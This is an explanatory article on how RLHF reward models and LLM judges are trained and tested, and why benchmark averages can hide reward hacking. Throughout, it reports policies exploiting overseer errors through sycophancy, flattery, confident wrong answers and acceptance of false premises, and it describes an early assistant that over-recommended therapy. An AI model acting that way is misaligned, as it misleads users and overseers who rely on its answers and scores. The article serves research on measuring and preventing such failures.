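# Why downstream task scores can hide reward model failures

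## How reward models are trained, used and tested

Language models first learn to continue text by training on very large collections of writing. Developers then train them further to answer questions and follow instructions, a stage called post-training. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, an *overseer* scores them, and an algorithm changes the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The overseer can be a human rater, a second model, or a program that compares a final answer with an answer key. Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*.

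Some of the reward a policy gains in training comes from better answers, but some may come from answers that the overseer wrongly scores as better. Gaining reward from these errors is *overseer exploitation*, a form of reward hacking. After training, developers report the policy's results on benchmarks, called its *downstream task scores*. Many benchmarks consist of *verifiable tasks*, such as math and coding, where a fixed procedure marks each answer right or wrong. A policy could do well on all of these tasks and still have learned to exploit its overseer's errors, for example through flattery.

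*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides post-training into three methods. Instruction fine-tuning gives the model example answers to imitate. Preference fine-tuning shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify, mostly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which scores the model's outputs with a *reward model* fitted to human preferences. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) scores outputs with an automatic check instead. RLVR is the newest method and now attracts most of the innovation, but it has not replaced the reward model. The last training stage of DeepSeek-R1, the model that made RLVR famous, combined automatic checks for reasoning problems with reward models for general prompts.

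### From comparisons to a score

The standard RLHF recipe comes from InstructGPT, an OpenAI model described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers. Training GPT-3 to imitate these answers produced the starting policy. The contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one.

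The reward model is itself a language model, except that its last layer outputs a single number instead of a next word. Developers fit that number to the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. For a prompt $x$ and two answers with scores $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, the probability that a person prefers the first is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

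where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. Equal scores mean a 50% chance. A lead of 1 means 73%, and a lead of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over all pairs.

This formula doesn't include the reason for a choice. If people tend to pick answers laid out as lists, list formatting earns reward whether or not it helped anyone. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one of the two answers had list structure, annotators had picked it 65.5% of the time.

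The labels are also noisy. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Reward models trained on their choices predicted the preferences of those contractors 72.4% of the time and of contractors outside the training data 69.6% of the time. So it is normal for a reward model to get more than a quarter of human choices wrong, and such a model may already predict a person's choices about as well as another person would.

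### Raising the score

With the reward model fixed, the policy writes answers to a new set of prompts, and training raises their average score minus a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy at the start of training. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the two give every answer the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities diverge. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. Ouyang and colleagues included the penalty to limit overoptimization, which is training past the point where true quality starts to fall even as the score rises.

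The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Each answer's starting probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. With $\beta = 0.1$, if one answer scores 0.5 higher than another, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148. A small but consistent error in the reward model can therefore cause a large change in behavior. The penalty limits how far the policy moves but doesn't distinguish reward for quality from reward for a mistake.

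Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this goes wrong. A behavior becomes more common exactly when it correlates positively with that exponential factor across the starting policy's own answers. They tested this on *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. For each factual question in which the user stated a wrong belief, they generated 64 answers that went along with the belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Using the same reward models to select the highest-scoring of several sampled answers made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

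Several algorithms do the work of raising the score:

- PPO (proximal policy optimization), which InstructGPT used, updates the policy in small steps and limits how much any one step can change it.
- GRPO (group relative policy optimization) samples a group of answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.
- DPO (direct preference optimization) skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on the comparison pairs themselves.
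- Best-of-N leaves the policy unchanged: it samples N answers and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest.

The overseer can also be an *LLM judge* instead of a reward model like InstructGPT's. An LLM judge is a language model that grades answers according to written instructions. Developers use these judges to supply rewards and to score benchmarks. A *rubric* is a list of criteria for one prompt, and a judge marks each criterion as met or not met. Rubrics let developers apply reinforcement learning to tasks with no answer key, such as creative writing or health advice.

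### Quality, bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum:

$$J(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + B(y) + \varepsilon.$$

$r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's true quality, $B$ collects the judge's biases, such as extra credit for length or flattery, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. Noise mostly cancels over thousands of answers, but bias does not, because it favors the same features every time, and a policy can learn to produce those features. In reward hacking, the average of $B$ rises during training while the average of $r_{\text{true}}$ stays flat or falls. The training curve shows only $J$, which rises whether the gain comes from quality or from bias.

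The biases are large enough to matter, and they differ between LLM judges and reward models. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time and compared model preferences with human ones. LLM judges picked the sycophantic version about 75 to 85% of the time, while people picked it about 50% of the time. The reward models in the same experiment were close to the human rate on sycophancy, but they disagreed with the human majority more than half the time on jargon and vagueness.

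*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, four of them at or near the state of the art. When a correct answer opened with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the models' accuracy at ranking it above a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average. Adding a user's wrong suggestion to questions that each model otherwise ranked correctly made the models favor the wrong answer in 24 to 63% of cases. The direction of a bias can also differ between models, so it has to be measured. The oldest of the five rewarded wordiness, while several newer ones penalized it, probably because their makers had curated the training data to remove the old bias.

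An exact-answer check registers almost none of this, because a learned bias can affect the score only by changing the final answer. On a typical math benchmark, a program extracts the final answer, discarding the features that $B$ depends on, then compares the answer with the key and records 1 or 0. If the key is 42, a reply that praises the question, runs to three times the necessary length, declares complete certainty and ends in 42 gets a 1, as does a bare "42". If both replies end in 41, both get a 0, and the confident one loses no more than a hedged one would. Sycophancy is even harder to detect this way, because a policy can only side with a user who has expressed an opinion, and ordinary math problems contain none.

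### Three kinds of test

The most common test of a reward model is its accuracy on labelled pairs of answers. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the share of pairs that the reward model ranks in the same order as the true reward. Once someone has collected the answers and marked the better one in each pair, they can score any number of reward models without any training runs.

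But during training the reward model scores answers from the current policy, which may be quite unlike those in the benchmark. Accuracy also ignores the size of the gap between two scores, which strongly affects training. Razin and colleagues prove, for a simplified kind of policy, that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make learning arbitrarily slow if it gives nearly equal scores to all the answers the policy is likely to produce.

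Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, prove a stronger limit on testing whether a reward model has been repaired. They construct four situations in which a developer corrects a length bias. Any score computed on a fixed set of answers is the same in all four. After training, the first policy has improved without drifting toward another bias, the second has improved but drifted toward one, the third has traded one bias for another without improving, and the fourth has got worse. The situations differ only in the starting policy. Even a developer who knew the true quality of every answer in the fixed set could not tell them apart.

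Task scores avoid the mismatch because they come from the trained policy's own answers, but they measure only what the answer key covers.

A developer can also measure the overseer's errors on the trained policy's answers by sampling answers after training, getting a more trusted judgment of each, and counting how often the overseer scored them too high. This test comes closest to measuring $B$ on the kinds of answers that training has pushed the policy toward. It is also the most expensive test, since it needs a training run, or at least best-of-N selection, plus expert raters or a stronger judge. The trusted judge may also share the overseer's bias, in which case the test will miss the errors that bias causes.

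Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking length, expressed confidence and sycophancy in the policy's answers before and after a repair, as an easier but partial check. It catches changes only in those three features, but it would still improve on current practice. Of the 30 published works they surveyed on correcting reward bias, none reported enough to show that a correction had removed a bias without shifting it elsewhere, and none measured expressed confidence in the trained policy's answers.

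### What an average can hide

Here is an invented example. A developer runs ten benchmarks before and after a round of training. Eight cover math or coding, and each rises by 3 points. A chat benchmark does not move. An honesty benchmark falls by 20 points. The average changes by

$$\frac{8 \times 3 + 0 - 20}{10} = +0.4.$$

The average score across the ten benchmarks still rises, because honesty would have to fall by more than 24 points to lower it. A table of the ten separate scores would show the problem, but only because the developer happened to include an honesty benchmark. Without that benchmark, the average over the other nine rises by 2.7 points and the problem would not appear in the table.

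Lamparth and colleagues saw something similar in a real training run. They trained a small Llama model with GRPO against a strong public reward model, and subtracted a penalty for each token, or word fragment, to discourage long answers. Under the heaviest penalty, average length fell from 204 tokens to 170, as intended, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, did not change. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, where it has to produce the answer itself, dropped from 0.56 to 0.41. Runs without the penalty showed neither shift, so the penalty caused both, and a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed them.

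### The case for task scores

TriviaQA, which revealed the problem, is also a task benchmark. This supports the opposing view that a developer who watches a broad set of task scores already has a decent way to detect reward model failures. Task scores are cheap and repeatable. They do not depend on a rater's mood or an LLM judge's bias toward flattery, and a charming style cannot make a wrong answer correct. A badly broken reward model may also damage the policy broadly enough to lower its task scores. In the PPO experiments in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the least accurate reward models tended to produce policies with lower task averages.

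RLHF lowered InstructGPT's scores on several public benchmarks, including tests of reading comprehension and translation, a drop that Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". But human raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's by a wide margin, even when the raters had supplied none of its training data. The lower scores were therefore a real loss but weak evidence that the policy was exploiting flaws in the reward model. The team recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original text-prediction training into RLHF, without changing the reward model. In a run where the reward model was at fault, the same fix could restore the benchmark scores and hide the failure.

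Benchmarks also cover only some kinds of work, so a steady task score doesn't rule out failures on other kinds, though a fall in the score is good evidence that something has gone wrong. About 18% of the customer prompts that Ouyang and colleagues collected asked for classification or question answering, which automatic metrics handle well, while about 57% asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming.

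## What published training reports measure, from 2022 to 2026

The evaluation section of a training report shows which failures its developer was in a position to notice. Four works make a useful comparison:

- Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT on the choices of hired contractors.
- Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained an early assistant at Anthropic, the company that now makes Claude, on the choices of crowdworkers.
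- Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained a reasoning model with automatic checks, then added a reward model that had learned from another AI's choices.
- Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods against ten failures, including sycophancy and deception. This is a research study and not a model release.

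This is a chosen sample, not a random one, so the table can't show how common any practice is.

| | Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Bai and colleagues, 2022 | Guo and colleagues, 2025 | Chen and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of headline results on verifiable tasks | Minority; human preference is the main metric | Some; an average over seven benchmarks stands beside human ratings | 19 of 21 rows in the main results | Three benchmarks, as a pass-or-fail check only |
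| Preference tests | Contractors, including a group outside the training data | Crowdworkers | An LLM judge on two benchmarks; public votes | None; LLM judges grade behavior instead |
| Honesty or sycophancy tests | Truthfulness and invented facts; no sycophancy test | Truthfulness; no sycophancy test | Factual recall; no sycophancy test among the main benchmarks | Both, with several benchmarks each |
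| Measure of overseer error | Reward model accuracy on new contractors | A second reward model, and human ratings of checkpoints | One plot of reward against a coding score | Manual check of about 25 examples and 25 responses per benchmark |
| Same judge in training and evaluation | Partly; the contractors did both, with a new group as a check | Partly; crowdworkers did both | Different model families, but a shared prompt format | In some experiments, yes; the main ones used separate tests |
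| Reward curves | Final reward at different settings | Yes, through training | One, from a run with reward hacking | Scores of every method tried |

### Human ratings up, benchmarks down

Contractors compared InstructGPT's answers with GPT-3's on prompts from customers who had supplied no training data. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They also judged each answer on 11 yes-or-no questions, such as whether it made up facts. On tasks where the answer should draw only on a supplied text, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3's.

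Several public benchmarks went the other way. These are scores for the largest models. The prompts for the first three benchmarks contained no worked examples, while the TruthfulQA prompt included six sample questions with answers:

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Imitation only | RLHF | RLHF with text prediction mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, reading comprehension | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP, reading comprehension | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
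| French-to-English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| TruthfulQA, % true and informative | 25.1 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |

TruthfulQA is a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. Plain RLHF tripled the share of good answers on it but lowered the SQuAD score by 20 points. The team mixed text prediction back into training to reduce the benchmark losses, and this gave up a little of the TruthfulQA gain. Task scores and honesty scores can therefore move in opposite directions within one training recipe, so neither is a substitute for the other.

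Most of the fall on DROP had already appeared in the "imitation only" column, where the model had only imitated the contractors' example answers and no reward model was involved. This makes it harder to blame the reward model. On SQuAD and translation, most of the fall appeared only with RLHF. If a report gave just the first and last columns, readers couldn't tell these cases apart.

Ouyang and colleagues also tested the reverse, whether training on public benchmark tasks produces a model that people like. They fine-tuned one GPT-3 model on FLAN and another on T0, two large collections of such tasks. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. The FLAN and T0 models also did slightly worse than the model trained only to imitate example answers.

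Human ratings also exposed poor settings of the KL penalty. Raters gave low marks to a run with no penalty, which leaves the policy freest to exploit the reward model, and to a run with a very heavy one. Settings in between did best. The contractors' ratings were also used to choose the final checkpoints, as well as to test the models before publication.

The InstructGPT team found some failures only by using the model. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. Accepting a false premise is closely related to sycophancy, but no benchmark in the paper measured how often the model did this. InstructGPT also hedged on easy questions. The team had told contractors to reward humility, and suspected that they therefore favored hedged answers and that the reward model learned to do the same. TruthfulQA results show how much hedging can matter. When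 the prompt told the plain RLHF model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain, 88% of its answers were true, but only 38% were both true and informative.

### A second reward model as a check

Bai and colleagues tested the reward model more directly than the other three teams did. They split their human comparisons into two halves and trained a reward model on each. They then trained the policy against one reward model and used the other only to score it.

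If the scores from both reward models rise together, the policy has probably learned something that people in both halves of the data preferred. If only the training score keeps rising, the policy is probably exploiting errors specific to that reward model. The two scores agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples, after which the training reward model gave the higher score. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones.

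This check needs no new human labels, although each reward model gets only half the data. Its weakness is that both models learn from the same crowdworkers. If those workers tended to prefer flattery, both curves would rise together. The team acknowledged that the two models may fail in correlated ways.

They called it more rigorous to have people compare checkpoints of the policy with one another. The gap between two reward model scores predicts how often people should prefer the higher-scoring answer, so these comparisons can test the reward model. Crowdworkers found that the assistant improved a lot during training, but their choices did not match the reward model's predictions. Much of the mismatch arose because the policy's answers had moved away from those in the reward model's training data.

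The reward model was also less accurate at comparing good answers. Its accuracy was 74% on comparisons from the early models and 67% on those from the later RLHF models. Accuracy measured before training would therefore have overstated the reward model's accuracy on the answers that the policy later produced.

Meanwhile, RLHF lowered the small models' scores on capability benchmarks. It raised the larger models' average when the prompt contained no worked examples and left it unchanged when the prompt did. TriviaQA was the only benchmark on which the larger models did not improve.

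Earlier in the project, many policies responded to any hint of displeasure by recommending therapy or other professional help. The team plotted the harmlessness and helpfulness scores separately and traced this behavior to overoptimization for harmlessness. The harmlessness score had reached the top of the range found in the human data, while the helpfulness score could still rise. MMLU does not test for this behavior, because a model answering multiple-choice questions has no opportunity to recommend therapy.

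### Two rows out of 21

The main results table in the 2025 DeepSeek-R1 report has 21 rows. Of these, 19 give scores based on checking answers against a reference, a set of tests or a fixed rule. The other two are for AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, where an LLM judge, in this case OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, compares answers to open-ended requests.

The DeepSeek-R1 report shows that models with similar scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, can differ widely on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the responses. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained only on automatic checks, scored 77.9% on AIME, and the final DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8%. On AlpacaEval, they scored 24.7 and 87.6.

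The last round of training introduced the helpfulness reward model. Across that round, AlpacaEval rose from 62.1 to 87.6 and Arena-Hard from 75.6 to 92.3, while AIME gained less than 2 points. The team had made the reward model's training data by asking DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model, to choose between pairs of answers. The prompts used the format of Arena-Hard, one of the two benchmarks with the largest gains.

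The gain may still be real. The evaluation judge came from another company, which should reduce the chance of a shared bias, though perhaps only modestly, because DeepSeek-V3's training data included many web pages with answers written by OpenAI models. Better evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where the public votes between two anonymous models. A week after its release, DeepSeek-R1 shared first place there in a ranking that adjusts for style, including length and formatting. So people liked the answers for more than their style, but people can also like an answer that is wrong.

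To counter known biases, the team matched the lengths of preferred and rejected answers in the reward model's data, asked DeepSeek-V3 for four judgments per pair with the two answers in random order, and showed the evaluation judge only the final summary of each answer. It also confined preference rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training with them risked reward hacking. Neither the 21 rows nor the six public safety benchmarks in the same report test sycophancy. The safety benchmarks cover topics such as harmful requests, social bias and unnecessary refusals.

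### Why verifiable benchmarks dominate

The most obvious reason training reports favor automatically scored tasks is that human evaluation is expensive. Guo and colleagues sampled 64 answers to every AIME problem to get a stable average, which is easy when a program marks them. Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor label most comparisons to save money. Bai and colleagues described human checks of their checkpoints as slow and expensive.

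A fixed answer key also lets one laboratory reuse another's results. DeepSeek had trouble getting access to OpenAI's o1 model from mainland China, so it copied o1's scores from official reports. This filled 11 of the 21 rows in o1's column of the results table, all of them for verifiable tasks, but left the rows for AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard blank.

Verifiable benchmarks have also come to define what counts as ability. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an openly published post-training recipe, starts from the criticism that earlier open models did well on chat evaluations such as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard but lagged in "core capabilities". Its examples are MATH and GSM8K, two sets of math problems, and IFEval, which uses a program to check whether an answer follows instructions about its form. The criticism was reasonable, since a model that scores well with an LLM judge but fails at arithmetic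 has a real defect.

Still, the advantages of verifiable benchmarks are smaller than they look. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks that found high or very high saturation in 29, meaning that the best models' scores are too close together to distinguish the models well. It also cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Public test questions also leak into training data. DeepSeek removed about six million texts from its mathematics data alone because they might overlap with test questions, and acknowledged that its filter could not catch paraphrases.

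### What a capability check can rule out

Chen and colleagues had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce one failure at a time in small open models. They used verifiable benchmarks in a narrower role, to reject any method that did too much damage to general capability. The check consisted of 300 MMLU questions, 200 GSM8K problems and 200 IFEval prompts. A method failed if the 95% confidence interval for its score on any benchmark lay entirely below the original model's interval.

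Some arithmetic shows how large a drop can get through. For a score $p$ on $n$ questions, the interval extends about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

on each side. With 200 questions, that is 6.8 points at a score of 60% and 5.5 points at 80%. Two such intervals stop overlapping only when the scores differ by about twice as much, or 11 to 14 points. Chen and colleagues give nearly the same figure: drops smaller than roughly 11 to 13 points pass.

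IFEval fell for the best method on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12.0 points on five of them. Each result passed the interval comparison on its own, but together they look like a real loss. If training had no effect, all ten scores would fall only about one time in a thousand. The true odds are less extreme because the runs are not fully independent, as several share a starting model and all use the same prompts. A standard test of the difference between two scores would have been stricter than comparing intervals, flagging drops of about 8 to 10 points at this sample size.

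The check can rule out a collapse in school mathematics, exam knowledge or the ability to follow simple formatting rules, but not a moderate loss in any of them or a loss of any size in other areas, such as creative writing or long conversations. The team accepts both limits. The check also can't show whether a method reduced sycophancy or only trained the model to score well on the sycophancy benchmark, since either kind of model could pass.

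In the study, agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks per failure, while a further benchmark stayed hidden from them. The team also ran Petri, a tool in which one AI model generates scenarios to draw out bad behavior and a judge model grades the conversation. The best methods beat the untrained models on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures, and on almost every Petri comparison. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the gains did not generalize.

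In one side experiment, an agent that could submit only unusually novel methods did at least as well as the ordinary agents on the sycophancy benchmarks, but its winning method did worse on sycophancy under Petri. The extra tests were useful here because the benchmark scores alone did not show the problem, though this was a single run.

### An audit of the benchmarks themselves

Adding alignment benchmarks helps only if they measure the right things. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, May 2026) audits what ten influential alignment benchmarks score. The team chose them for their relevance to claims about how models behave with users and did not aim for full coverage. Five grade single answers or compare models by preference: TruthfulQA, IFEval, MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena and Arena-Hard. WildBench draws on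 real chat logs, and the other four test interaction with a user. The team used an eleventh benchmark, JudgeBench, which tests LLM judges, as a control. They later added five more, including MMLU-Pro and RewardBench, to answer the objection that the sample was too small.

Two outside coders read each benchmark's documentation and gave it 0, 1 or 2 on eight features. These include whether the benchmark tests how a model handles unclear requests, whether it tests memory over several turns and whether it tests how the model repairs misunderstandings. A 0 meant the benchmark did not score the feature, and a 2 meant it measured the feature explicitly. The coders had to support every score above 0 with a quotation. Their agreement across all 128 scores for the 16 benchmarks, corrected for chance, was 0.87, where 1 is perfect. They agreed much less about unclear requests (0.58 in the main audit),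 so the results for that feature deserve more caution.

The clearest gap was in verification support, the audit's term for whether an answer helps the user check it, for example by citing evidence or signalling uncertainty. None of the 16 benchmarks scored this. Only one gave even partial credit for letting the user steer how the model works. Verification support matters for overseer exploitation because a user who can't check an answer has to judge it by how convincing it sounds, and a policy can learn to sound convincing.

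Benchmarks that use realistic prompts still leave out features of real interaction. WildBench draws its tasks from more than a million real conversations but grades one response at a time, so it does not cover most of the interactive features. Arena-Hard takes its prompts from Chatbot Arena but covers fewer of the features than Chatbot Arena does.

The audit did not count tests of sycophancy or judge error because neither was among its eight features. Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that a list drawn from research on reward hacking would have produced a different audit. They also address the main argument for ordinary benchmarks, that only tests of the model alone are cheap, repeatable and comparable between laboratories. They agree that comparison matters, but argue that current practice often puts it ahead of measuring the right thing. They propose holding the surrounding prompts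 and tools constant so that tests of interaction become comparable too.

A small experiment tested three models under four sets of instructions, and coders graded 180 conversations. Instructions that asked for help with checking raised Claude Opus 4.7's average score for verification support from 0.42 to the maximum of 2. The same instructions left GPT-4o at 0.33. A single score for each model would miss this difference, which matters to anyone building a product with the model.

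### Where practice has improved

The best change since 2022 is that sycophancy and deception now have their own public benchmarks. Chen and colleagues could test for sycophancy with SycophancyEval and ELEPHANT, then confirm the result on SYCON-Bench, which the agents had never seen. InstructGPT's developers had noticed that the model accepted false premises but had no rate to report. Developers such as DeepSeek have also become more careful about length and formatting.

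It is still easy to optimize for the same test that measures the final result. In a final experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and kept the one with the best Petri score, 65%, against 72% for the released model. The Petri score was both the search target and the headline result, whereas in the main experiments Petri was an independent test. The team's week-long searches on two larger open models also optimized directly for Petri scores.

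In 2022, Bai and colleagues compared a reward model's predictions with people's choices as training went on. The other three works do not include this comparison. It would have required crowdworkers to compare only a few checkpoints from each run, but that still means paying people again every time the policy changes.

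## RewardBench 2: seventeen reward models and one benchmark average

Developers choosing a reward model want to predict how good a policy it will produce. To test how well a benchmark predicts this, Malik and colleagues trained the same starting policy with PPO against 17 reward models and compared the resulting policies' average scores on nine tasks. The average was clearly lower for the very bad reward models but barely differed among the others.

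RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six areas: factuality, precise instructions, math, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. For most prompts, the reward model scores four answers and gets credit if it scores the only correct one highest, so guessing would earn 25%. None of the six areas tests whether a reward model favors flattery or agreement with a mistaken user.

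The starting policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that the Allen Institute for AI had trained on example answers. It averaged 54.1 on the nine tasks. A sister model that the institute had trained with DPO averaged 60.3, which gives an idea of how much improvement was available. The 17 runs fall into these groups:

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Policy's average after PPO | Best-of-N average |
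|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu models, with normal training data | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 |
| Built on Tulu, flipped preferences (1) | 42.0 | 56.4 | 49.8 |
| Built on Tulu, flipped preferences (2) | 21.9 | 54.2 | 39.7 |
| Built on Tulu, flipped preferences (3) | 6.1 | 38.0 | 20.8 |
| Two built on Tulu, trained only on another preference dataset | 65.6 to 66.7 | 57.0 to 58.5 | 49.2 to 50.0 |
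| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 | 54.7 to 56.4 |

The best-of-N column uses a different set of tasks, so its numbers are comparable with one another but not with the PPO column.

The nine normal reward models differ by up to 19 points on the benchmark, but their policies' averages differ by at most 1.2. The best policy of all came from the second-least accurate of the nine. The correlation between benchmark score and policy average is about −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with only nine runs.

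The correlation across all 17 runs is 0.72, but it falls to 0.21 without the run whose reward model scored 6.1. That model scored far below chance because it had learned to prefer wrong answers.

The reward model that scored 21.9 did slightly worse than guessing, and the policy trained against it ended at 54.2, almost exactly where it started. A developer who compared this run with the 16 others would notice the missing improvement, but would see from this run alone only that the policy's score on the nine tasks had not dropped, even though the reward model was nearly useless.

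The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores but produced some of the worst policies. They share a Llama base model with the starting policy and differ from it only in later training. Malik and colleagues repeated these runs with a weaker KL penalty, and the gap remained. They also found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from the model they were built on. This may contribute to the problem, though the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

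Other benchmarks would not have revealed this. On the original RewardBench, the five reward models with a mismatched base or dataset scored highest of the 17.

### What the nine tasks can show

Malik and colleagues took the nine tasks from the Tülu 3 evaluation suite, leaving out HumanEval (a coding test) and DROP, but they do not list the nine. They do name the seven tasks in their best-of-N experiment: GSM8K, MATH, IFEval, AlpacaEval 2, HumanEval+ (which runs tests on short programs), BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning problems) and PopQA (which asks for facts, many of them obscure).

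The Tülu 3 suite also contains MMLU, TruthfulQA and a group of safety tests, so the nine PPO tasks are probably these seven plus two of those.

Few of these tasks could reveal that a policy has exploited its reward model. PopQA penalizes an invented fact and an honest "I don't know" equally. AlpacaEval 2 includes open-ended requests where flattery could appear, but its LLM judge may reward flattery, so a more sycophantic policy might score higher. TruthfulQA, if it is among the nine, could detect some loss of truthfulness. None of these tasks is designed to test whether the policy agrees when a user states a wrong opinion.

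Even then, a 10-point fall on TruthfulQA would lower the nine-task average by only 1.1 points, slightly less than the spread among the nine normal reward models. These reward models may produce equally good policies, or the policies may differ in ways that the tasks don't measure. Deciding between these explanations would require directly testing the 17 policies for honesty and sycophancy.

### What choosing the best checkpoint leaves out

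For each run, Malik and colleagues reported the best intermediate checkpoint instead of the last one. Suppose one policy's task average rises from 54 to 58 to 60 and stays there, while another's rises the same way and then falls to 47. The second policy has a serious overoptimization problem, but both would appear in the results table as 60.

Reporting the best checkpoint makes sense because developers can release any checkpoint they save, so the best one shows how good a policy they could have obtained from a reward model. Some failures are still visible, such as the policy that scored 38.0. If the untrained policy had counted as a checkpoint, no run could have scored below its 54.1.

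But judging whether a reward model breaks down under optimization pressure also requires the final score. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports both numbers from a best-of-N test. A reward model chooses among 1 to 32 answers, and a curve shows how often its choice is correct as the number of answers grows. More answers make it more likely that one is right, but also that the reward model will overrate a wrong one. The "maximum achieved performance" is the highest point on the curve, and the "end score" is the value at 32 answers. A gap between the two is a direct sign of overoptimization, and many of the reward models had such a gap on a coding benchmark.

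Selecting checkpoints by task score can also keep failures that task scores don't reveal. If flattery increases throughout training while the task average peaks near the end, the checkpoint with the best average will already be quite sycophantic. The selection removes checkpoints whose task scores have fallen, but those failures are the easiest to see.

### Why accuracy predicts best-of-N better than PPO

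Malik and colleagues also tested 113 reward models with best-of-N. The starting policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt, each reward model chose one, and the team scored the chosen answers on the seven tasks listed above. The correlation between RewardBench 2 score and task average was 0.87. Of the 17 reward models used in the PPO runs, the one with the highest RewardBench 2 score also had the highest best-of-N average, 56.4. With PPO, it produced a policy that averaged 54.5, almost no better than the starting policy.

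Best-of-N is very similar to what an accuracy benchmark tests. The reward model ranks a few finished answers from a policy that never changes. Its choices can move the output only a limited distance from the starting policy, a KL divergence of at most

$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N},$$

or about 1.8 for 16 answers. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N. PPO has no such guarantee, because the policy keeps changing and the reward model has to score whatever it writes next.

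Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, compared the two methods in a more controlled setting. They trained ten reward models from the same Llama model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each reward model then took a turn as the reference reward, with the other nine as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, the team calculated how much of the possible improvement a policy achieved when it trained on the substitute:

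$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^{*}) - J(\pi_0)}.$$

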